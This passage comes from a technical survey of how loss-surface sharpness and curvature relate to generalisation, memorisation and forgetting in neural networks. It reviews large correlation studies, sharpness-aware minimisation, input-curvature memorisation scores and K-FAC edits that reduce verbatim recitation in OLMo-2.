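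The main objection to their explanation is that large batches reduce accuracy because the network is updated too few times, as the title of *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) suggests. With 50,000 training images, one pass through the data takes about 195 updates with batches of 256, but only 10 with batches of 5,000. *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), a survey, describes experiments that traced the lost accuracy to the small number of updates and recovered all of it by adapting that number. It also describes training on ImageNet with batches of up to 8,192 images and no loss of accuracy, using a gradual warm-up and a learning rate that increased with the batch size.

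Keskar and colleagues trained their networks until the loss stopped improving, so the networks were not obviously undertrained. Either way, an experiment that changes only the batch size can't show whether sharpness affects accuracy, because batch size might affect each separately and so make them correlated.

### Thousands of networks

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) varied seven settings: batch size, learning rate, weight decay, optimiser, depth, width and dropout (randomly switching off units during training). They tried three values of each, which gave 3⁷ = 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. Repeats and a second dataset of house-number photographs brought the total to more than 10,000. They stopped each run when the cross-entropy on the training data reached about 0.01. Otherwise, some networks would have fitted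 the data more closely than others, and the training loss alone could have predicted much of the generalisation gap.

Kendall's rank correlation, τ, was used to test 40 measures. For each pair of networks, a measure scores 1 if the network with the higher value of the measure has the larger generalisation gap, and −1 if it has the smaller one. τ is the average score over all pairs, so a τ of 0.4 means the measure orders 70% of pairs correctly.

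A measure can get a high τ for a trivial reason. Depth had a strong effect on the gap in these networks, so a measure that detected depth and otherwise guessed at random would have a τ of 0.362. Jiang and colleagues therefore also calculated τ within small groups of networks that differed in only one setting, and averaged the results. The depth detector scores only 0.11 on this stricter test. Some of the results were:

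| Measure | τ over all pairs | Average τ when one setting changes |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case sharpness relative to the size of each weight | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| Generalisation bound based on worst-case sharpness | 0.400 | 0.398 |
| PAC-Bayes bound based on random weight changes | 0.293 | 0.360 |
| Variance of the gradients at the end of training | 0.311 | 0.292 |
| Length of the weight vector | 0.073 | 0.052 |
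| Number of weights | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Bound based on the largest singular value of each layer | −0.537 | −0.434 |

The measure in the first row is the inverse of a change in the weights, not a second derivative. Jiang and colleagues looked for the largest change, relative to the size of each weight, that kept the training error at or below 10% even in the worst direction they could find. The measure's average τ was 0.516, slightly better than that of the true gap with added random noise of standard deviation 2 percentage points. It worked best when depth, learning rate or weight decay changed, with a τ above 0.7 for each, and worst when dropout changed, with a τ of 0.148.

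Jiang and colleagues also tested whether the measure was still informative when some of the settings were already known. In the worst case across all choices of up to two known settings, it removed about 5% of the remaining uncertainty about which of two networks had the smaller gap. This was the best result of any measure, but they call their method only a "small step" towards establishing causes.

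### Why another large study disagreed

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected to the averaging, arguing that a theory of generalisation should hold in every setting it claims to cover. To test measures by this standard, they compared pairs of configurations that differed in one respect, such as three layers against four, and trained each configuration from ten random starts. The sign error is the share of the resulting 100 pairs of networks that a measure puts in the wrong order.

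Dziugaite and colleagues judged 24 measures by their worst sign error in any comparison, rather than by their average. A measure that is always right in 99 comparisons and always wrong in one has an average sign error of 1% but a worst of 100%. The study used more than 1.6 million rankings of networks trained on CIFAR-10 and images of house numbers, and every measure had at least one comparison in which it was wrong every time.

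Most measures correctly predicted the effect of a larger training set, but none reliably predicted the effect of changing the depth. A PAC-Bayes measure based on flatness worked well when the depth went from three layers to four, but failed completely from four to five. Almost all its failures with depth were on CIFAR-10, where the smaller networks overfitted badly.

The studies also used different networks. Most of the networks in Jiang and colleagues' study used dropout, while none in Dziugaite and colleagues' did. Dziugaite and colleagues discarded comparisons in which the difference in generalisation was too small to distinguish from noise. This left only 328 of the 4,000 comparisons for changes in width. Without this filter, random differences can raise or lower a measure's score.

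The PAC-Bayes measures based on flatness did well on average in both studies, so much of the disagreement is about whether to judge a measure by its average or its worst case. The worst case is a reasonable test for a theory meant to explain why networks generalise, but it is too strict for a claim about correlation, since an imperfect measure will almost certainly fail somewhere among thousands of comparisons.

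### Sharpness-aware minimisation

If flatness causes good generalisation, training a network to be flatter should help. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, introduced the best-known method for doing this, usually called SAM. Instead of minimising the loss at the current weights, it tries to minimise the highest loss within a distance ρ of them. Each update has four steps:

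1. Compute the gradient g of the mini-batch loss at the current weights w.
2. Move uphill to w + ρg/‖g‖, which is approximately the point of highest loss within distance ρ.
3. Compute the gradient at that point.
4. Go back to w and take an ordinary descent step with the gradient from step 3.

The method ignores how the uphill move depends on w, because accounting for this would require the Hessian. Each update still needs two gradient computations instead of one.

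The two-weight network f(x) = abx shows why this favours flat regions. At (2, ½) the loss is zero, so ordinary gradient descent stays there. Suppose SAM starts a tiny distance from this point, with ρ = 0.1. If ab is slightly above 1, the uphill step reaches about (2.024, 0.597), where the gradient is (0.124, 0.422). If ab is slightly below 1, it reaches (1.976, 0.403), where the gradient is (−0.082, −0.403). As the weights cross back and forth over the valley floor, these gradients nearly cancel, leaving a sum of (0.042, 0.019). Descent therefore lowers a more than b, and the weights drift towards (1, 1), the flattest point. This is the mechanism of self-stabilisation, except that SAM moves up the valley walls by design and doesn't need a high learning rate.

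Foret and colleagues let ordinary SGD make up to twice as many passes through the data as SAM, because SAM computes an extra gradient at each step, and reported the better of SGD's results. Averaged over five runs, SAM reduced the test error of a wide residual network from 2.2% to 1.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 16.1% to 12.8% on CIFAR-100. For another architecture with only basic data augmentation, it reduced the error on CIFAR-100 from 19.7% to 14.6%. SAM also made training more robust to wrong labels.

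These gains are large, but lower sharpness may not have caused them. In an initial experiment, Foret and colleagues included the second-order terms that SAM leaves out. This should have made it better at minimising the nearby worst-case loss, but the results got worse. SAM also worked better when each processor computed the uphill move from its own part of the batch than when all processors shared one move. This suggests that the benefit depends on how the loss behaves on small groups of examples, not only on how flat the full training loss is.

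A quantity can be worth reducing during training without being a good predictor of generalisation. Weight decay shortens the weight vector and usually improves test accuracy, but in Jiang and colleagues' study the length of the weight vector hardly predicted the generalisation gap. Jiang and colleagues also point out that penalising a measure might fail to help because the optimiser already keeps it low, so such a failure doesn't show that the measure is a poor predictor.

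### Flat solutions that memorise

The three cases Wen and colleagues found among ReLU networks differ only in small details of the architecture. The inputs are lists of d entries, each 1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two. They measured flatness by the Hessian trace and trained the networks with SAM on one example at a time, a method that theory links to a low trace.

Consider a network with two layers of weights and biases in the first layer, and let d be 30. For a training example xᵢ, a hidden unit can compute

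ReLU(xᵢ·x − 29)

The unit outputs 1 when x is xᵢ. Any other input differs from xᵢ in at least one entry, so its inner product with xᵢ is at most 28 and the unit outputs 0. A network with one such unit for each training example can fit all the labels, but it outputs 0 for every input outside the training set.

This network can also be as flat as any network that fits the data. A unit with activation h and output weight v contributes h² + 31v² to the squared length of the output gradient, where the 31 comes from 30 incoming weights and a bias. This contribution is at least 2√31·|hv|. On each training example the products hv must add up to the label, which is 1 or −1, so the squared length is at least 2√31, or about 11. With the factor of ½ in the squared loss, the Hessian trace of any network that fits the data has the same lower bound. The memorising network reaches this bound if its weights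 are suitably scaled.

A network with four hidden units, each responding to one combination of the first two entries, classifies every possible input correctly. Its Hessian has the same trace as the memorising network's, and in Wen and colleagues' experiments, SAM failed to find a network that generalised.

Removing the biases prevents this kind of memorisation, because ReLU(xᵢ·x) also responds to many other inputs. Wen and colleagues prove that all the flattest networks then generalise, with a test error of at most about d/n for n training examples, up to logarithmic factors. SAM learned the rule perfectly with 30 input entries and 100 training examples.

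SAM also generalises if the network has biases but divides the hidden activations by their overall length, a simplified form of the layer normalisation used in transformers. Low sharpness alone does not explain this. The data are artificial and the networks are small, but the memorising network is a counterexample to the claim that flatness always ensures generalisation.

### Modern training methods and transformers

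The large correlation studies used small convolutional networks. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) tested networks and training methods closer to current practice. They trained image classifiers from scratch and fine-tuned pretrained transformers for images and text. They used several versions of adaptive sharpness, so simple rescaling can't explain their results.

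Andriushchenko and colleagues found that sharpness was not a good indicator of generalisation overall. It correlated positively with the generalisation gap only in restricted settings, and the correlation was much weaker for vision transformers. Sharpness tended to vary with the learning rate and other training settings, and these settings could help or harm test performance depending on the task. In several cases, sharper networks did better on data that differed from the training data. The researchers therefore warn against the general claim that flatter minima generalise better.

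This doesn't contradict the positive correlations that Jiang and colleagues found, because a correlation in one set of networks may not hold in another. Flatness and accuracy will go together if a higher learning rate increases both, but flatter networks may be worse if a higher learning rate damages useful features during fine-tuning.

### Sharpness at a distance

*How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) suggests that some earlier tests failed because they measured the loss too close to the minimum. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues trained about 50 networks in each of 12 settings, with different learning rates, batch sizes, amounts of weight decay and momentum. They kept only the networks with a training loss of at most 0.01.

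They measured the Hessian trace for changes relative to the size of each weight. For a finite version, they changed every weight at random by an amount with a standard deviation of half its size, then divided the average rise in the loss by the square of 0.5. For very small changes, this calculation would give half the trace and so rank networks in the same order. Any difference between the two rankings therefore comes from the size of the changes.

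The distance made an enormous difference. The first three columns of numbers show the share of all pairs that each measure ordered wrongly:

| Setting | Ordinary trace | Finite trace | Function norm | Finite trace and function norm, where they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 55.4% | 13.3% | 25.7% | 1.5% |
| VGG13, CIFAR-10 | 63.3% | 21.2% | 24.1% | 2.8% |
| ResNet18 without batch normalisation, CIFAR-10 | 63.4% | 19.1% | 16.2% | 1.5% |
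| VGG13 without batch normalisation, CIFAR-10 | 56.8% | 17.5% | 13.1% | 3.4% |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | 84.8% | 26.6% | 12.0% | 9.4% |
| Wide residual network without batch normalisation, CIFAR-100 | 58.1% | 46.3% | 29.1% | 31.3% |

Batch normalisation rescales a layer's activations using their average and spread across a mini-batch. In all six settings, the ordinary trace did worse than chance. For the vision transformer, the network with the higher trace usually had the smaller generalisation gap. Using the largest eigenvalue instead of the trace made much less difference than changing the distance.

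A likely reason is that confidence reduces the curvature of cross-entropy. Suppose two networks classify an example correctly. Network A has a margin of 10, which falls by 24t when its weights change by a fraction t in some direction. Network B has a margin of 6, which falls by only 6t. At t = 0, A's curvature is 0.026 and B's is 0.089, so A looks flatter because it is more confident. At t = 0.5, A misclassifies the example with a loss of 2.13, while B still classifies it correctly with a loss of 0.05. The finite measure reflects how far the weights can move before mistakes appear, much like the best measure in Jiang and colleagues' study.

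The function norm measures complexity by the overall size of a network's logits on a fixed set of inputs, after subtracting each input's mean logit. To combine it with sharpness without choosing a formula, Cheng and colleagues looked only at pairs in which one network was lower on both measures, and counted how often that network had the larger gap. The last column of the table shows the results.

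Some of the improvement comes from leaving out the pairs on which the measures disagree. If two measures each get 20% of pairs wrong, and their errors are independent, they agree on 68% and are wrong on only 6% of those. The same calculation for the four CIFAR-10 settings gives error rates of 3% to 8%. The observed rates are lower in three of the four, so the two measures seem to complement each other. However, combining them gives no prediction for the pairs on which they disagree.

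The choice of complexity measure matters most when the networks differ greatly. In a pool of all four kinds of CIFAR-10 network, the finite trace was wrong on 2.1% of the pairs where it agreed with the function norm, but on 29.9% of the pairs where it agreed with the length of the weight vector.

However, the function norm may partly predict overconfidence. The generalisation gap here is a difference in loss, which can grow without any new errors. If a network misclassifies a test example with a margin of −2, doubling the logits raises the loss from 2.13 to 4.02. The results are strong evidence that finite sharpness and logit size predict the gap in loss, but weaker evidence that they predict accuracy. They also don't explain the wide residual network in the last row, where no pair of measures worked well.

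### The lowest possible sharpness

In *Flatland*, Galli, Fox and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when training drives sharpness as low as it can go. For a classifier with K classes, they used the squared loss averaged over the K outputs. The second derivative of this loss with respect to each bias in the last layer is exactly 2/K, whatever the other weights are. These second derivatives are diagonal entries of the Hessian. Sharpness is the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, which is at least as large as any diagonal entry, so it can never be below 2/K, or 0.2 for ten classes.

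They trained networks on 5,000 images with full-batch gradient descent and the largest steps they could use. At every update, their method doubled the step size until the loss exceeded a limit, or halved it until the loss was within the limit. The limit allowed temporary rises in the loss, so training was at the edge of stability from the start.

In some runs, the sharpness fell to exactly 2/K within about 100 updates, learning almost stopped, and accuracy stayed at chance. With ten classes, the loss got stuck at about 0.09, the value for a network that outputs 0.1 for every class, since (0.9² + 9 × 0.1²)/10 = 0.09. In at least one layer, more than 95% of the units output zero, and the gradients for the hidden layers nearly vanished. The Hessian still had negative eigenvalues, so these points were saddles, from which the loss can fall in some directions.

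In other runs, the sharpness stayed slightly above 2/K, and these runs often reached a very low training loss and high test accuracy. Since self-stabilisation keeps the sharpness at or below about 2/η, a learning rate of K forces it down to 2/K, while a lower one lets it stay above that value. Keeping the learning rate below K turned failed runs into successful ones.

These experiments refute the idea that lower sharpness always means better generalisation, and they show why a fair comparison needs networks with similar training losses. They leave open whether flat minima generalise better, because the flattest points weren't minima. Galli and colleagues caution that larger experiments are needed to confirm the differences in test accuracy.

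### Choosing between trained networks

People usually choose between trained networks by testing them on validation data. This can fail if the network will be used on a different kind of data, for example when a chemist validates a model on known families of molecules and then applies it to a new family. A measure computed from the training data alone would be valuable in such cases if it could identify the best network.

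Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, tested this on predictions about molecules, proteins and the response of cancer cells to drugs. For each task, they repeatedly trained pools of 48 fully connected networks with different learning rates, sizes, dropout rates and amounts of weight decay. They compared validation loss with sharpness and with a measure based on the size of the activations, which they derived from a bound on the Hessian and which takes less computation to calculate than sharpness.

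On the molecular tasks, validation loss was still a useful guide to loss on the new data, with rank correlations of 0.44 to 0.77 between the two. On the two protein tasks, where the correlations were 0.01 and −0.10, another guide would have been most useful, but flatness didn't help. On the protein-core task, the predictions of networks chosen by validation loss had an average rank correlation of 0.320 with the measured values. The average was 0.312 for networks chosen at random, 0.303 for those chosen by the activation measure, and 0.229 for those chosen for the lowest sharpness. Among networks of the same architecture, the sharper ones tended to do better on the new proteins.

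On most tasks, the activation measure correlated with the gap between the loss on new data and the training loss. This isn't enough to choose a network, because the loss on new data is the training loss plus the gap. Suppose one network has a training loss of 0.1 and a gap of 0.3, and another has a training loss of 0.5 and a gap of 0.1. Someone who chose between them using a perfect measure of the gap would choose the second, even though its loss on new data is 0.6 and the first network's is 0.4. Jiang and colleagues avoided this problem by stopping all their networks at about the same training loss, but someone choosing between candidate networks can't usually assume that their training losses match.

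On the other protein task, the typical network chosen by the activation measure had 99.8% of its hidden units inactive and predicted almost the same value for every protein. The measure's choices still had a lower squared error than those of validation loss in all 20 repetitions, because the new proteins were so different from the training data that a constant guess was hard to beat on squared error. A constant guess is useless for finding the best protein, however. The collapsed networks had a sharpness of exactly 2, which is Galli and colleagues' lower limit for a network with one output, so picking the flattest candidate can mean picking one that has learned almost nothing.

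## Curvature and memorised examples

A network that fits all its training data may have learned some answers from general patterns and simply stored the others. For classifiers, a common definition of memorisation comes from Vitaly Feldman and compares networks trained with and without an example. Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links*, write it as

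memorisation of example i = P(network gives label yᵢ, trained with i) − P(network gives label yᵢ, trained without i)

The probabilities are over the randomness of training. If 95% of the networks trained with a photograph predict its label, but only 15% of those trained without it do, the photograph's score is 0.8. Mislabelled examples usually score high, because nothing else in the data suggests the wrong label.

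For language models, memorisation usually means verbatim recitation. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) counts a sequence as memorised if a model given its first 32 tokens reproduces the next 32 exactly when it always picks the most probable next token. The researchers question whether such a strict test is a robust definition. The test can also give a different result from Feldman's score. A model may perfectly recite a text that appears 100 times in its training data, even though Feldman's score for any one copy is near zero.

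### Curvature with respect to the input

Computing Feldman's score takes thousands of training runs. In *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023) propose input curvature as a substitute that needs only one run. They take the matrix of second derivatives of an example's loss with respect to its pixels and estimate the sum of its squared eigenvalues. Squaring keeps positive and negative curvature from cancelling. For example, eigenvalues of 3 and −3 add up to 0, but their squares add up to 18.

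The estimate uses the same two-gradient approximation as for Hessian-vector products, but with input gradients. It takes the difference between the gradients at x and at x + hv, where h is small and v is a random vector of 1s and −1s. The squared length of this difference, averaged over many choices of v, is about h² times the sum of squared eigenvalues. Garg and colleagues also average the result over all passes through the training data.

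Averaging over training affects what the score measures. For a ReLU network with two classes, the sum of squared eigenvalues is

[p(1 − p)‖u‖²]²

where p is the probability of the correct class and u is the input gradient of the difference between the two logits. (This holds as long as no unit switches on or off.) If u stays the same while p rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the score becomes more than 600 times smaller. A high average can therefore mean that the output is very sensitive to the input, or that the network took a long time to become confident about the example. Both are plausible for an example that the network has to memorise.

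Garg and colleagues compared their scores with published estimates of Feldman's score. The cosine similarity was 0.82 on CIFAR-100 and 0.72 on ImageNet, which they consider a close match for such long lists of numbers. But two unrelated lists of positive numbers can also have a high cosine similarity. For independent scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, it is 0.75. Memorisation scores aren't spread evenly, so 0.75 isn't the right baseline here, but a correlation coefficient would still have been more informative.

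Their experiment with deliberately wrong labels is easier to interpret. They changed between 1% and 10% of the labels, trained a network on the altered data, and ranked the examples by input curvature. On CIFAR-10 with 1% wrong labels, a randomly chosen mislabelled image ranked above a randomly chosen clean one 97.4% of the time. With 10% wrong labels this fell to 92.9%, slightly below the 93.4% of an established method for finding label errors. On CIFAR-100, input curvature scored 90.9% with 1% wrong labels and 84.3% with 10%.

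The ranking also exposed errors in the original datasets. Without weight decay, 36 of the 60 CIFAR-100 images with the highest curvature, and 45 of the top 100 in ImageNet, belonged to pairs of duplicates with different labels. Garg and colleagues count these as memorised, but a network gives the same output for identical images, so it can't fit both labels. The loss on such a pair is lowest when each label gets a probability of ½, which is also where p(1 − p) is largest. High input curvature can therefore also be a sign of conflicting labels that the network can't fit.

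### A bound on memorisation

Ravikumar and colleagues looked for a theoretical reason for the link. Suppose the training set contains a close neighbour of example i. A network trained without i still fits the neighbour. If the loss has little curvature around i, its loss on i is low too, so including i in the training set would have made little difference. For a loss between 0 and L, they derive

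memorisation of i ≤ (expected input curvature at i, trained without i) / L + c

Here input curvature is the trace of the input Hessian, not the sum of squared eigenvalues. The constant c is the same for all examples, and it is small only under strict conditions:

- Removing one example must hardly change the average loss on new data.
- The generalisation gap must be small.
- The network's expected loss must be close to the best achievable.
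- The second derivatives must not change quickly between nearby inputs, and each example must have a near neighbour in the data.

The first three conditions are hard to meet because c multiplies each of these quantities by roughly the number of examples. With 50,000 examples, the term for the generalisation gap is about 200,000 times the gap divided by the maximum loss L. Memorisation is at most 1, so the bound is uninformative unless the gap is below 0.0005% of L. The last condition is also hard to meet, because the examples that networks memorise are often unusual and have no near neighbour.

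Ravikumar and colleagues tested the bound on 1,000 networks trained on CIFAR-100 and 100 trained on ImageNet. They sorted the images into 50 bins by memorisation score and plotted each bin's average score against its highest input curvature. The points lay close to a straight line, except at the ends.

This shows that the two quantities are related, but it doesn't confirm the theorem. The theorem rules out images with high memorisation and low curvature, so testing it requires the lowest curvature in each bin, not the highest. The experiment also measured the sum of squared eigenvalues instead of the trace used in the theorem. Doubling all the eigenvalues doubles the trace but quadruples this sum, so a linear relationship with one is not linear with the other.

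### Copying in diffusion models

Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step, and they sometimes reproduce a training image. In *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether input curvature can detect this copying without generating any images. They trained models on small sets of photographs and faces, and counted a generated image as a copy if it was much closer to one training image than to any other. With 128 ImageNet photographs, 0.1% of the generated images were copies after 3,000 training steps and 99.8% after 150,000. With 2,048 photographs, the share never rose above 0.57%.

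The average input curvature on the training images rose along with the share of copies, although it began to rise before any copying. In the face models, the curvatures on validation and training images diverged at about the time copying began to increase sharply. In the photograph models, the validation curvature reached a minimum and then rose while the validation loss kept falling, so the loss alone would not have revealed the copying.

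The results for single images were much weaker. When copying began, the copied images had higher curvature as a group than the others. But once the model was reproducing every training image, an image's curvature did not predict how often the model copied it. Sule and colleagues also warn that the gap between training and validation curvature peaks when copying is already common, so stopping training at the peak would be too late.

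They derive a new bound that doesn't require every image to have a near neighbour. Its main term is proportional to the input curvature of a model trained without the image, times the squared distance to the nearest training image. They control the first-order term with Ma and Ying's inequality between the input gradient and the gradient with respect to the first-layer weights. But this bound also contains a constant that can grow with the number of examples, and Sule and colleagues call the bound "a plausibility argument".

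### K-FAC

To find where a network stores memorised examples, researchers need the curvature with respect to the weights. They often estimate it with K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which approximates the Fisher matrix one layer at a time.

Suppose a layer multiplies its incoming activations a by a weight matrix W, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The gradient with respect to W is then gaᵀ. Now change W in the direction uvᵀ, where u and v have length 1. This change makes the layer respond to the input pattern v by adding u to its output. Its curvature in the Fisher matrix is

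mean of (g·u)²(a·v)²

K-FAC replaces the mean of the product with the product of the means:

mean of (g·u)² × mean of (a·v)²

The calculation then needs only two small matrices, A, the average of aaᵀ, and G, the average of ggᵀ. They are usually called covariances, although the means are not subtracted. If v is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue μ, and u is an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λ, the approximate curvature along uvᵀ is λμ. For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs, A and G together have 116 million entries, compared with 1.6 quadrillion in the layer's block of the Fisher matrix.

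The approximation is exact if the activations and the gradients are unrelated across examples. It fails if, for instance, one example has a = (1, 0) and g = (1, 0), and another has a = (0, 1) and g = (0, 1). The true curvature is then ½ in two directions, one for each example, and zero in the two directions that combine one example's activations with the other's gradient. K-FAC gives ¼ in all four. It also omits the links between layers, which can be strong in language models.

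### Sharp one by one, flat on average

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) uses K-FAC to separate memorised content from the rest of a network. Earlier work had associated memorised examples with high curvature, but Merullo and colleagues look for memorised content in low-curvature directions.

These two statements are compatible because one is about single examples and the other is about an average. Suppose there are 1,000 examples, and the loss on each has curvature 100 along a private direction that affects no other example and curvature 1 along a direction that all the examples share. When the loss is averaged over all the examples, the curvature along each private direction falls to 100/1,000 = 0.1, while the curvature along the shared direction stays at 1. The shared direction therefore has ten times the curvature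 of each private direction in the average, although it has only a hundredth of the private direction's curvature for a single example.

Curvature in the Fisher matrix is never negative, so averaging dilutes the curvature of the private directions but does not cancel it. This contradicts Merullo and colleagues, who write that these directions "largely cancel in the average". The more often a text is repeated, the less its private direction is diluted. If 20 of the 1,000 examples were copies of one text, that text's private direction would have an average curvature of 2 and would look more like shared structure than the shared direction does.

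K-FAC can exaggerate the contrast. If each example's private activations and gradients are orthogonal to those of every other example, K-FAC spreads the private curvature over every pairing of a private activation with a private gradient. For example, 1,000 directions with curvature 0.1 become a million directions with curvature 0.0001.

The evidence that individual memorised examples are sharp is also less direct than it seems. Merullo and colleagues cite Garg and Ravikumar, among others, but acknowledge in a footnote that both measured curvature with respect to the input rather than the weights. A steep response to the input makes a steep response to the weights plausible, since the first layer links the two, but doesn't guarantee it.

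Measurements at one layer of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model with 7 billion weights, support the main idea. Memorised text activated the flattest half of the directions 23% more strongly than ordinary text did, while ordinary text activated the steepest tenth 26% more strongly than memorised text did.

### Deleting the flat directions

Merullo and colleagues then removed the flat directions from the model:

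1. Run about 20 million tokens of text through the model to estimate A and G for each layer. The labels for the gradients come from the model's own predictions.
2. Write each weight matrix as a sum of pieces, one for each pair of eigenvectors of G and A.
3. Keep the pieces with the highest curvature λμ until they account for 60% of the total curvature, and delete the rest.

They edited three of the model's 32 layers. To test the result, they collected passages of training text that the model could recite, along with famous historical quotations whose last eight tokens it could complete. They compared their edit with BalancedSubnet, a method that learns which weights to switch off from a list of memorised texts, and with simply deleting the smallest singular values of some weight matrices, which uses no curvature at all:

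| Edit to OLMo-2 7B | Exact recitation of training text | Exact recitation of quotations | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| Flat K-FAC directions deleted | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| Small singular values deleted | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so the K-FAC edit raised this loss by about 0.18. The quotations are the harder test, because none of the methods had used them. BalancedSubnet mostly removed texts like those on its list, while the K-FAC edit also worked on texts that had not been identified for removal. However, the K-FAC-edited model still completed 23.8% of the quotations at least approximately.

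Deleting small singular values (third row) did about as well, which weakens the case for curvature. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the large singular values may happen to line up with the steep directions, but they didn't test this directly. K-FAC did better in a version with 1 billion weights, where it reduced recitation of the quotations to 27.7%, compared with 39.6% for deleting small singular values.

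The K-FAC edit also worked better than deleting singular values in a vision transformer trained on ImageNet with random labels on 10% of the images. Before the edit, the network gave the random label for 81.6% of these images and the true label for 10.5%. After the edit, it gave the random label for 3.5% and the true label for 66.5%, and accuracy on validation images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. Deleting singular values removed just as many random labels, but the network then gave the true label for only 58.9% of the mislabelled images, and validation accuracy rose only to 67.8%. So the network had learned enough to classify most of the mislabelled images correctly, but had been giving the memorised labels instead.

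Merullo and colleagues still used some labels, in the form of known memorised texts, to choose which layers to edit and how much to delete. They don't claim to have erased the memories permanently. When they changed the position of the prompts, the average length of exact recitation rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. Their employer, Goodfire, describes the method in its explainer *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* as not yet mature and sometimes heavy-handed.

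### Arithmetic, facts and logic

The edit affected some abilities far more than others. These are scores out of 100 for the 7B model:

| Task | Before | After the K-FAC edit | After BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |
| Logical deduction with three objects | 56.4 | 60.8 | 56.8 |
| Trivia questions with a source text | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| Trivia questions from memory | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
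| Mathematical word problems | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 27.2 |

In one word problem, the edited model gave the same reasoning as before until the last line, where it added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. On factual questions, accuracy fell most for rare relations. It fell by 78% on questions about the chief executives of companies, but hardly changed for common relations, such as a country's largest city. The averaging example predicts this, since a fact used in many texts has a higher average curvature.

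Merullo and colleagues consider it possible that the model had memorised its arithmetic, but they also suggest that exact calculation may need specialised directions that little else uses. The averaging example is consistent with both explanations, because averaging dilutes a general method for addition that matters in one text out of 1,000 just as much as a memorised sentence that appears once. The curvature also depends on the sample of text, so the same directions could look steep in a sample with more arithmetic. General damage to the model is a less likely explanation, because BalancedSubnet raised perplexity more but harmed arithmetic much less.

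The logic results also call for caution. Performance held up on most of the logical tasks, but the score on a task about following directions fell from 70.8 to 62.4. In Merullo and colleagues' example of improved Boolean reasoning, the edited model reaches the right answer, "False", by wrongly evaluating "False or not True" as true and then making a second mistake that cancels the first. Because Boolean questions have only two possible answers, a gain of a few points is weak evidence of better reasoning.

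### Follow-up work in 2026

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, repeated the experiment with the exact Fisher matrix of each layer, which rules out K-FAC as the source of the effect. They trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 plus 500 images of random noise with random labels. When they kept only the 45 or so steepest directions in the first layer, accuracy on real images stayed close to its maximum, but accuracy on the noise images fell from 100% to below 30%. In the last layer, however, accuracy on real and noise images rose together as they kept more directions.

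The data used to compute the Fisher matrix also mattered. Bernstein and colleagues gave 10% of the real images wrong labels. Editing one of the later layers separated clean from mislabelled images well if they computed the matrix on clean images only, and less well if they included the mislabelled ones. Editing all the layers together separated them only if the matrix was computed on clean images. This limits the method's practical use, because someone who knows which labels are wrong can remove those examples and train again.

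They also trained small transformers to infer a linear rule from a few examples in the prompt. These models first learned to handle new rules, then overfitted to the rules in the training set. Deleting flat directions from one of the feed-forward layers recovered about half of the lost performance on new rules. The same edit to the attention layer in that block made the model worse.

Other researchers use the flat directions to add knowledge. Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026), in *CrispEdit*, write new facts into language models by changing the weights only along directions that K-FAC identifies as flat, and report an average loss of less than 1% in other abilities. In a small image classifier, where they could compute the exact curvature, K-FAC preserved the old task almost as well as the exact curvature did. Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *CurvDelta*, restrict fine-tuning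 and unlearning in a similar way, and estimate the curvature from only 256 samples of web text. The averaging example suggests a risk for rare facts. If none of the 256 samples uses a fact, that fact adds nothing to the estimated curvature, so the restriction does nothing specific to protect it.

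## Curvature of pretrained language models and forgetting after fine-tuning

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict large amounts of text, mostly from the web. Before release, developers usually fine-tune the model on a much smaller set of examples, such as instructions with good answers, and often round its weights to fewer bits to save memory, which is called quantisation. Both steps can damage abilities the model already had. Researchers call this damage catastrophic forgetting when fine-tuning causes it.

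### A quadratic account of forgetting

Let Δ be the total change that fine-tuning or rounding makes to the weights w, and let H be the Hessian of the pretraining loss L. If pretraining ended near a minimum, the gradient is small and

L(w + Δ) − L(w) ≈ ½ΔᵀHΔ = ½‖Δ‖²κ

Here κ is ΔᵀHΔ/‖Δ‖², the curvature along Δ. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to explain forgetting by how far the weights move and how sharply the old loss curves in that direction. The largest eigenvalue of H matters only as an upper limit on κ.

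Two models with two weights each show the difference:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature in the two directions | 100 and 1 | 20 and 5 |
| Rise in loss after a change of (0.01, 0.3) | 0.050 | 0.226 |
| Rise in loss after a change of (0.1, 0.1) | 0.505 | 0.125 |

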